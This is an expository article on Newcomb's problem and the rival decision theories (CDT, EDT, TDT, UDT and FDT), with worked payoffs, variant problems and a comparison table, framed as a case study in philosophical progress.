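# Updateless and functional decision theory as a case study in philosophical progress

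## Newcomb's problem and what would count as philosophical progress

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its options will lead to. Most of the field builds on the idea that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Since 1969 philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. The disagreement makes no difference for most choices, but it matters when someone can predict what the agent will do, or when another agent is going through the same reasoning.

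Between 1999 and 2017, a small group outside academic philosophy worked on such choices on mailing lists and web forums. They developed timeless, updateless and functional decision theory as rivals to the two rules that philosophers had been defending. Much of the discussion happened on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence that opened in 2009. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI, employed several of the participants and published some of their papers.

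It is hard to tell whether these outsiders advanced a problem in philosophy. A physicist can support a new theory with an experiment, and a mathematician can offer a proof, but philosophers have no comparable procedure and disagree about what progress in their subject would look like. This section covers the original problem and its numbers first, then possible standards for progress.

### Two boxes and two ways to count

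The puzzle came from William Newcomb, a physicist in California. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), a mutual friend told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it at a cocktail party, and Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in an article. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick asked readers to imagine a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including those of people much like the reader in this same situation.

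The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The being has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent knows all of this.

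| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes.

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, sets out the two standard theories by the probabilities that each one uses. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent asks how likely each state of the world is on the assumption that it performs a given act. Writing a for the act, s for a state, and U(a, s) for the value of doing a in that state:

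EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box, because it picks the act that would be the best news. With these payoffs, it expects more money from one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent weighs only the effects of its act. The states in the sum must be ones that it is certain it cannot control, and it uses their plain probabilities, which stay the same for every option:

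CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

- One box: 1,000,000 × p
- Both boxes: 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Here p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly 1,000 higher for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

### The two arguments

The case for two boxes needs no probabilities at all. Decision theorists call it the dominance argument:

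1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does now can change which.
2. If it is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
3. If it is empty, taking both boxes brings $1,000 instead of nothing.
4. When one option does better than another in every state that the agent cannot influence, a rational agent takes it.
5. So a rational agent takes both boxes.

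A friend who sat behind the table and could see into the opaque box would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever she saw inside.

If the argument has a weak point, it is the fourth premise. Dominance reasoning fails for some choices. A student might reason that, whether she passes or fails the exam, she would rather not have studied, so she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying changes her chance of passing. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about Newcomb's problem similarly objected that the argument wrongly assumes the contents of the box are probabilistically independent of the choice. A defender of taking both boxes answers that causal independence is what matters, and that the contents are causally independent of the choice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* attributes the difference between the two theories to which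 kind of independence they require of the states in a decision table.

The case for one box starts from the results. Philosophers know it as the "why aren't you rich?" argument:

1. People who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.
2. The agent has no reason to think itself an exception.
3. The aim of the choice is to end up with as much money as possible.
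4. A way of choosing that predictably leaves its users poorer than an available alternative is not the rational one.
5. So a rational agent takes one box.

Again, the argument depends most on the fourth premise. The standard reply, summarized in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, is that the predictor has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions. Two-boxers took all the money available to them, which hardly ever included the million, while one-boxers had $1,001,000 available and left $1,000 behind. On this view, comparing their winnings shows who was offered more but is little evidence of who chose well. Wedgwood, who sides with the two-boxers, writes that "leaving money on the table is just foolish."

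*Two-boxing is irrational* gives a subtler argument for taking one box. Once an agent believes it will take both boxes, it needs an aim that justifies the choice. That aim can't be getting rich, because the agent now expects only a thousand dollars. The only aim left is to get more than it *would* get if it took one box, and the paper argues that this is not an intelligible aim. A defender of CDT will answer that acting for a purpose always means trying to get more than one otherwise would, and neither side has shown that the other contradicts itself.

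### A copy, a lesion and a button

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In one version, the players are a computer program that cares only about its own money and an exact copy of it in a distant room, with the same inputs. Each may either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. The payoffs match the table above, with "the copy sends" in place of "the box is full". A CDT agent takes the thousand because it cannot causally influence the copy. But the two programs are deterministic and identical, so they must make the same choice, and the program will get either a million or a thousand. Many people find defection absurd here, including some who are inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Leslie (1991) argued that an agent with an exact duplicate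 can use "quasi-causation". For example, if he wants a bird killed in the duplicate half of a universe, he need only throw a stone in his own half. Leslie credited the philosopher David Lewis with hinting at some of this in a 1979 paper on the prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem, but complained that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

The smoking lesion problem, by contrast, seems to favor CDT. In it, a lesion gives people a taste for tobacco and separately causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and cancer is worth −1,000,000, every carrier develops cancer, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers carry the lesion. The EDT formula gives −799,000 for smoking and −200,000 for abstaining, so an EDT agent apparently gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion that its choice cannot affect. Under CDT,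 smoking is better by 1,000 whatever the agent's own chance of carrying the lesion, and nearly everyone agrees with that verdict. Defenders of EDT reply that if the agent notices its craving before it decides, choosing to smoke gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also permits smoking. This reply depends on the lesion working only through cravings that the agent can observe.

Anyone who wants to cooperate with the copy and also smoke must explain how the cases differ, because in both the act is correlated with something it does not cause. One possible difference is the source of the correlation. The program and its copy act alike because the same computation produces both acts, whereas the lesion computes nothing. The new theories build on that difference. In the strict sense, a Newcomb-like problem is a choice whose payoffs depend on a prediction or copy of the chooser's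 own decision, which excludes the lesion case.

CDT also faces a problem case, which Wedgwood credits to the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. It values that outcome at +10 if it is not a psychopath and at −90 if it is, and not pressing is worth 0. The agent is almost certain that only a psychopath would press. If it currently assigns a probability below 0.1 to being a psychopath, the CDT sum for pressing is positive and the agent presses, even though pressing gives it nearly conclusive evidence that it is killing itself. Wedgwood thinks a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and does not press the button. Neither standard theory yields both verdicts, and academic philosophers were also looking for a replacement. Wedgwood's uses CDT's uncontrollable states, EDT's conditional probabilities, and, in place of ordinary utility, a measure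 of how the options compare with each other within each state.

### Precommitment

Suppose a CDT agent hears about the boxes a day before the predictor studies it, and someone offers it a contract with a ruinous fine for taking both boxes. Signing happens before the prediction and helps cause it, so a CDT agent takes that effect into account. The agent expects $990,000 with the contract and $11,000 without it, so it would pay up to $979,000 to sign. If nobody offers a contract, the same agent with the same values takes both boxes the next day, even though it would have paid to prevent itself from doing so.

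EDT agents avoid this in the original problem but not when both boxes are transparent. In the transparent version, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An EDT agent that sees the million is already certain it is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the box's contents. It takes both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this, so such an agent hardly ever finds the large box full. Before looking, the agent would have paid a lot for a device that made it leave the $1,000 behind.

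Two-boxers reply that an agent may have excellent reasons to make itself irrational, and this reply deserves more respect than it sometimes gets. If an eccentric billionaire paid a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that seven is an even number, it might be wise to take a pill that produced the belief, even though the belief would still be false. Similarly, an agent's willingness to pay to become a one-boxer does not show that one-boxing is rational at the time of the choice. The opposing view is that a decision rule should not, by its own standards, give its user a reason to replace it. An agent whose rule meets this condition is reflectively consistent, and CDT agents in a world with good predictors do not meet it. One may also think that Newcomb's problem is a fair test and the billionaire's offer is a bribe, because the predictor pays according to the choice alone, while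 the billionaire pays for a belief regardless of what the agent does with it.

The parties disagree about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate. The desire to bind oneself is a curiosity if the theory evaluates acts given the agent's actual situation, but a sign that the agent's rule is wrong if the theory evaluates the rule or policy by which the agent acts. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which answer it is. Professional philosophers remain split, with more favoring two boxes than one.

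### What progress would be

Philosophical disputes often stay open for half a century. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) measured progress by "collective convergence to the truth" and argued that there has been much less of it on the big questions of philosophy than in the hard sciences. Part of his evidence was a 2009 survey of professional philosophers on thirty questions, including Newcomb's problem. Only one view had more than 80% support, and on 23 of the questions the leading view had less than 60%. He also noted that mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set them in 1900 and partly solved seven more, while philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports that some philosophers now retreat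 to the position that philosophical questions have no true answers, or that finding them was never a main goal.

Chalmers's explanation closely fits the two arguments about the boxes. He argues that experimenters and mathematicians start from premises that are extremely hard for anyone in their community to deny, whereas philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always contain a premise that opponents can easily reject. One-boxers and two-boxers each reject the fourth premise of the other side's argument. Chalmers wrote that the usual result is "sophisticated disagreement".

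Others think this is the wrong standard. Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, holds that philosophers have solved reasonably many big problems but overlook this because a successor problem on the same topic takes the old one's name. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, point out that optimists and pessimists have mostly assumed different definitions of progress without stating them. They borrow four possible definitions from the philosophy of science: philosophy might make progress when its accepted theories come closer to the whole truth, when it has fewer or less important unsolved problems, when philosophers know more, or when they understand more, meaning they can better explain and predict. They also distinguish progress from what indicates or promotes it, so a convergence of opinion may be evidence of progress without being progress itself.

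None of these definitions is generally accepted, so it is safer to judge the work on decision theory by four tests than to choose one definition. The tests are whether experts converged on an answer, whether anyone had to abandon or repair a position, whether the questions became precise enough for proof, and whether anyone found better questions.

Convergence here means agreement among qualified people, reached for shared reasons. The requirement of shared reasons matters for an internet forum, whose members may agree because people who disagreed went elsewhere. Chalmers allows that a subcommunity can converge on the truth while the profession as a whole does not. He counts this as a lesser kind of progress, since the wider community still cannot claim to know the answer. The philosopher Herman Cappelen is more generous. In his example, if one of us finds the gold coin in the haystack, we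 have found it. Dellsén and colleagues disagree because one person's gain may coincide with losses elsewhere, so they think progress should be judged across the community.

Eliminating views is a more modest and more common form of progress. Chalmers describes how philosophers respond to criticism by replacing crude versions of a view with refined ones, so they rule out only a small part of the range of possible positions at a time. The usual example of elimination is Edmund Gettier's 1963 counterexamples, which persuaded nearly all philosophers that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Wedgwood refines a view in the way Chalmers describes when he tries to accommodate Egan's button while staying close to CDT. Some complain that such results are merely negative. Stoljar answers that many philosophical problems consist of three plausible claims that cannot all be true, and that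 these problems can be solved only by rejecting or modifying at least one of the claims. The value of an elimination depends on how much the discarded view ruled out and how many similar views survive.

Proof has the advantage of compelling agreement. Chalmers's example from philosophy is David Lewis's formal argument, accepted by nearly everyone, that conditional probabilities are not in general the probabilities of conditional statements. Questions that become this tractable tend to stop counting as philosophy, as those of logic largely did. But a theorem about formally defined agents supports a conclusion about rationality only with a further premise that links the formal definition to the ordinary notion of rationality. Opponents can accept the theorem and still deny that premise as easily as any other.

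Better questions are the hardest to assess, because anyone can produce new ones. Dellsén and colleagues discuss the philosopher Justin Weinberg's suggestion that progress lies mainly in creating questions. They reply that a good question might only promote progress, so that its value would depend on what people later do with it. In a later paper, *What is philosophical progress?*, Dellsén, Firing and Lawler take a more inclusive view. They hold that progress consists in putting people in a position to understand more about how phenomena depend on one another, and that arguments, distinctions and counterexamples can all contribute to that. On either view, it is reasonable to require that a new question expose an assumption the old one hid, or allow an answer where the old one allowed only a standoff.

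The four tests can give different results for a single episode, as Descartes's argument about mind and body shows. Descartes held that matter simply is extension in space. He thought he understood extension and thought clearly enough to see that neither was the other, and he concluded that the mind is not material. Later philosophers and scientists dropped his premise, so his argument for dualism no longer worked. They came to see matter as something that fills space, and left open what that something is. Stoljar considers the problem solved in the form Descartes posed it. The episode therefore does well on the elimination test, and there is wide agreement that matter is not extension. But it produced neither a proof nor convergence on how mind and matter are related. In the 2009 survey, 57% of philosophers favoured physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it.

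Whether the episode also produced a better question is disputed. Stoljar thinks that present-day philosophers of mind are asking a new question, about consciousness and the matter that physicists describe. *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously* replies that some controversies in the field are essentially what they were in the seventeenth century. The disagreement depends on how finely one divides problems, and it also applies to Newcomb's problem. Someone who thinks the problem has always been "one box or two?" will see a stalemate in the surveys. Someone who thinks the question has become "which rule should an agent follow, if others can work out the rule?" may see the old problem as a special case of one that allows more definite answers.

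## What timeless, updateless and functional decision theory say

Each of the new theories is a decision procedure definite enough that one can work out what an agent using it would do with the boxes. In order of appearance, they are timeless decision theory (TDT), two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT1 and UDT1.1), and functional decision theory (FDT). An agent using any of them still maximizes expected utility. The theories differ from CDT and EDT, and from one another, in what the agent should suppose to be different when it imagines choosing otherwise, and in whether it should first update its probabilities on what it has seen.

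### Timeless decision theory

TDT modifies CDT, and the change is easiest to see in the causal diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each node in such a diagram stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct causal influence. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent cuts the arrows into the node for its act, sets that node to the act, and recalculates only what lies downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction are both effects of the agent's disposition at the time the predictor examined it. With the arrow from disposition to act cut, changing the act doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.

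Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, added a new kind of node, which stands for the output of an abstract computation. An agent can be uncertain about such an output in the way that a person is uncertain about a long sum she has not yet done. If several physical processes run the same computation, all of them descend from the one node. The agent treats its own decision as an output of this kind and proceeds roughly as follows:

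1. It draws a diagram with a node for the output of the computation it is now running, and arrows from that node to whatever runs or accurately models the computation.
2. It updates the diagram's probabilities on what it has observed.
3. For each available act, it sets the output of the computation to that act and recalculates everything downstream.
4. It performs the act with the highest expected utility.

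In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent and the agent's act descend from the same node. Setting that node to each act in turn gives the same expected payoffs as the EDT formula, so the agent takes one box. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, one node determines both programs' moves, so the TDT agent cooperates.

TDT differs from EDT in cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky's version uses chewing gum, because readers may find it hard to set aside the fact that smoking causes cancer. A gene makes people fond of gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum is therefore evidence of having the gene, but it lowers the risk of death for everyone. A TDT agent chews,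 because the gene does not run or model the agent's computation, so it influences the choice but is not affected by it.

Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the gum problem. Yudkowsky answers by using CDT's own verdicts. A CDT agent would pay to bind itself to one box before the prediction, but it would see no point in binding itself to avoid gum, because it already either has the gene or doesn't. So the problems differ in structure even by CDT's standards. A two-boxer can accept this and still deny that an agent that hasn't bound itself should take one box after the prediction. Yudkowsky also keeps the diagrams separate from the decision rule, so someone could accept the diagrams as a better picture of the situation but reject the rule.

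The procedure takes the diagram as an input, so someone must already know which processes in the world run the same computation as the agent. This may be far from obvious for processes that match the agent less closely than a copy or a good predictor does.

### A request after the coin has landed

The second step of the procedure, updating on observations, makes a TDT agent do badly in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, the forum's usual name for a nearly infallible predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Omega explains these rules and shows the agent that the coin landed heads.

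After seeing the coin land heads, the TDT agent assigns probability 1 to heads. It loses $100 if it sets its output to "pay" and nothing if it sets its output to "refuse". Omega's prediction on tails descends from the same node, so the diagram shows that a payer would have received $10,000 on tails. But the agent now assigns probability 0 to tails, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying. The agent therefore refuses, and an agent that predictably refuses gets nothing from Omega when the coin lands tails.

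CDT and EDT agents also refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, but the CDT agent has to be asked earlier. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent agrees if asked before the scan, because the simulation is then an effect of its decision. After the scan it refuses, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin. An EDT agent agrees at any point before it sees the coin, provided it regards its choice as strongly correlated with the simulation's. A TDT agent should do the same, since it treats the simulation as another run of its own computation. TDT therefore fixes how CDT handles copies, but it still has a problem with observations that EDT already had.

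An agent might also pay because it cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation inside Omega. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents who reason this way can end up paying. This reasoning requires a simulation detailed enough for the agent to wonder whether it is one. If Omega instead reads the agent's source code and proves what the agent would do, there is no simulation that the agent could be.

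### UDT1

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) dropped the updating step. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, a string containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. He then asked what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of something else.

Some consequences are direct. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y and runs on from there. Others are logical. A program might contain a different routine, written by someone else, that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of it, and the rest of that program's run also depends on Y. Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it. To specify a UDT1 agent, the designer supplies:

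1. a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, which are the ways the world might be as far as the agent cares about them;
2. a utility function U over combined execution histories, where a combined history E states how every program on the list runs from start to finish;
3. a "mathematical intuition" M, which gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X.

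McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an output as

UDT1: EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

with the sum running over all the combined histories. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y with the highest total. If it cares about each program independently of the others, U reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for what happens within it, and the weights do the work of prior probabilities. The agent never revises them. X enters the formula only as a label for the place where the agent's output has its effects.

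Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program with the coin as its parameter. The AI begins with a balance of $100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the answer is "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction routine on S and the same input, and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts "give $100". The utility function is half the final balance on heads plus half the final balance on tails. With a reliable predictor the figures are:

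| Output on "heads" | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays, even if Omega is not very reliable. Paying costs $50 on average, and the agent gains $50 on average for each percentage point by which deciding to pay raises the probability of a favourable prediction. Paying is therefore worthwhile if it raises that probability by more than one point.

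A natural objection to paying is that the agent can see the coin and knows it is in the heads case, where payers lose $100 and no later event will make up the loss. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a post reviewing the theory's history, describes the opposing attitude, that an observation locates the agent among the possibilities without eliminating the others. This does not explain why the agent should care about a possibility it knows is unrealized. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, traces UDT to several philosophical views, including that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes and that an agent does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton. Someone who holds those views can regard the $100 as producing a real benefit elsewhere. Others need another reason to pay, and the usual one is that the agent would have committed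 itself to paying before the toss. The issue does not arise in Dai's formalism, because the designer has already written both outcomes of the toss into the utility function.

Dai's second example is meant to allay the worry that an agent that never updates cannot learn anything. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time. Before each draw, it calls S with the history of colours so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. The score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour that came up. The AI's goal is to maximise its average total score over all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the balls.

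Suppose the first ball was red. Four of the nine remaining balls are then red, so a Bayesian would answer 4/9. The UDT1 agent keeps all 3,628,800 orders in its calculation, but half of them begin with a white ball. In those orders the program never calls S with the history "red", so what S returns on that input doesn't affect their scores. Of the other 1,814,400 orders, 806,400 continue with red and 1,008,000 with white. The best answer on average is therefore the p that maximizes 4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p), which is 4/9. In Dai's sample run, the predictions go 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and so on, always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left.

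A UDT1 agent acts like a Bayesian whenever its output on X doesn't affect what happens in the worlds where it doesn't receive X. Most everyday choices meet this condition. Counterfactual mugging is an exception, because what Omega does on tails depends on what S would return on heads.

Most of the difficulty now lies in the mathematical intuition. Dai lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem and calls his use of expected utility for it a "temporary placeholder". McAllister notes that the formalism does not specify how much of the programs' source code M can inspect. Dai's other open problem is how to translate people's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about the runs of particular programs.

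### UDT1.1

The algorithm Dai had written picks a single output for the input it has received, but when he worked through examples in 2009, he often spoke as if the agent found the best overall strategy and then followed it. He had assumed that the individual choices would together make up the best strategy, and in February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample.

Omega copies the agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy must answer A or B without communicating. If the answers differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything.

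The copy numbered 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on the input "1". Its payoff also depends on what S returns on the input "2", which that supposition does not determine. In the prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, supposing one answer fixes the other because both players receive the same input, but here the inputs differ. If the mathematical intuition assigns equal probability to the other copy's two possible answers, A and B are each worth $5 and the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first answer in the alphabet. The other copy reasons the same way and uses the same rule, so both answer A and get nothing. An intuition that copies of one program tend to answer alike doesn't help either, because it makes both answers look almost worthless.

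UDT1.1 has the agent choose a policy, a complete rule that assigns an output to every input it might receive. With two labels and two answers there are four:

| Answer if 1 | Answer if 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but this tie is harmless. The comparison of policies makes no use of the label, so both copies carry out exactly the same calculation and settle on the same row. Only then does each copy look up the answer for its own number. In McAllister's notation, for each policy f,

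UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent followed f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total and, on receiving X, returns f*(X).

A defender of UDT1 could reply that its agents succeed with some mathematical intuitions. If, according to M, S answers A on "1" and B on "2", each copy's best response is to answer that way. But these agents succeed because their designer solved the coordination problem beforehand and stored the solution in M. UDT1 gives no reason to prefer that M to the opposite one or to one that leads to failure.

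LessWrong has a similar example in which one of the coordinated answers is better than the other. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats its counterfactual answer as independent of its actual one, and gives that answer a probability below one third of being $20. It then calculates a higher expected payoff from asking for $10. UDT1.1 compares policies and chooses $20 in both cases. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains the failure by treating the versions of the agent in different situations as players in a game who all want the same thing. They can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own move. Asking for $10 both times is a Nash equilibrium, even though all the players would do better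 if they switched to $20 together.

The gain in coordination requires a great deal of computation. If an agent makes one of two possible observations at each of ten steps and has two acts available each time, there are 1,023 histories on which it might have to act, and so 2¹⁰²³ policies, roughly a 1 followed by 308 zeros. UDT1.1 also leaves open the same questions about M as UDT1. The same post adds that the agent needs an enormous amount of information about how its surroundings respond to every policy, and that problem descriptions usually supply this information without explaining where it came from. An ordinary Bayesian agent would learn much of it from observation.

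### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, went back to causal diagrams, kept TDT's idea of setting the output of a computation, and changed the treatment of observations. They state the new rule alongside the two standard ones. Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for its observations, and V for the value of the outcome. The operator do(…) cuts the arrows into a node and sets it, as a CDT agent does with its act. Each agent chooses the act a that maximizes:

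EDT: E[V | Act = a, Obs = x]

CDT: E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

In the third line, "FDT(P, G, x)" refers to the node in the agent's own model that represents what the FDT procedure returns given that same model and those observations. The agent can have a node for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain an accurate description of itself, so the apparent circularity is not a problem.

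FDT differs from CDT in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, while a CDT agent intervenes on a physical act. An FDT agent also doesn't update its probabilities on what it sees. Its observation determines which node it sets, because the function's output on seeing a full box and its output on seeing an empty one are separate nodes.

The graph has to record logical dependence, a link between two events that holds because both result from the same or related computations. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both display 7336 when people enter 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, yet someone who sees one can be fairly sure of the other, even if the machines have no common history. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, because the second would still be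 pink if the first calculator's owner had bought a green one. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator, and its errors weaken the link without breaking it. A lesion has no such link to the agent's choice, because it computes nothing that the agent computes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the slightly wider term "subjunctive dependence", which also covers ordinary causal dependence.

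In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the $1 million in the large box. It considers what its decision function returns on seeing that box full. Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large one empty, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time.

- One box on seeing it full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q
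- Both boxes on seeing it full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

The second figure can't exceed 11,000. To calculate it, the agent assigns most of the probability to the large box being empty, even though it can see that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They think an agent should entertain the hypothesis that it would have made different observations if it had acted differently.

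Yudkowsky and Soares support the verdict by comparing the transparent boxes with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once safe in the city, so they cannot honestly promise to, and she leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the lift. The two problems have the same structure, yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to wording deserve little trust. That conclusion does not favour one-boxing over refusing to pay the driver, since a person could become consistent by giving up either intuition. They also acknowledge that the driver has saved the agent's life, so gratitude may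 explain the willingness to pay.

Proponents of these theories have a more general reply to the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Whether one act dominates another depends on what is held fixed when comparing them. CDT's defenders hold the prediction fixed. If one instead holds fixed the match between prediction and act, one-boxing comes out ahead. Each theory thus has its own version of dominance, and citing CDT's version amounts to restating CDT. If this is right, dominance is not an independent argument for two-boxing, but one-boxers don't gain a neutral argument of their own either.

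### The verdicts side by side

The theories recommend different actions in three further cases. In the XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000 to treat. An honest predictor sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by sending $100. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is then proof that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* reports that a policy of paying loses $199 on average, because the letter then arrives 99% of the time, while a policy of refusing loses $100.

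In the mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim wires $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the program is running, CDT and EDT agents pay to avoid the larger loss, which makes them good targets. An FDT agent refuses, so it is rarely blackmailed. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after it has received the blackmail letter and knows that she has made a mistake. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

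In Death in Damascus, Death tells the agent that he is coming for it tomorrow, using an appointment book that perfectly predicts where the agent will be. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and it values survival at $1,000,000. A CDT agent wants to flee if it expects to stay, and to stay if it expects to flee. Under one proposed repair, it settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, where the two options look equally good. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would not pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave it a 50% chance of escape, because it already calculates its chances as if Death's location were independent of its own.

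| Case | CDT | EDT | UDT1.1 | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains, unless it can observe its craving | Smokes, on AlephNeil's reading | Smokes |
| Transparent Newcomb, box full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
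| Parfit's hitchhiker | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Labelled copies | Depends on its beliefs | Depends on its beliefs | Answers differ | Answers differ if it chooses policies |

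FDT pays in counterfactual mugging because the node for its output on heads also determines Omega's prediction on tails. The last row has a condition because the formula above selects one act for one observation, as UDT1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses among policies, and that both versions give the same answers to the dilemmas in their paper. The policy version of FDT agrees with UDT1.1 on every case in the table.

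They still differ on how to work out what would follow from a different output. An FDT agent does this by cutting and setting nodes in a graph. Dai wanted something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its output as it would on any other uncertain fact, including a mathematical one. LessWrong quotes Soares as saying that this is why Dai does not endorse FDT's approach.

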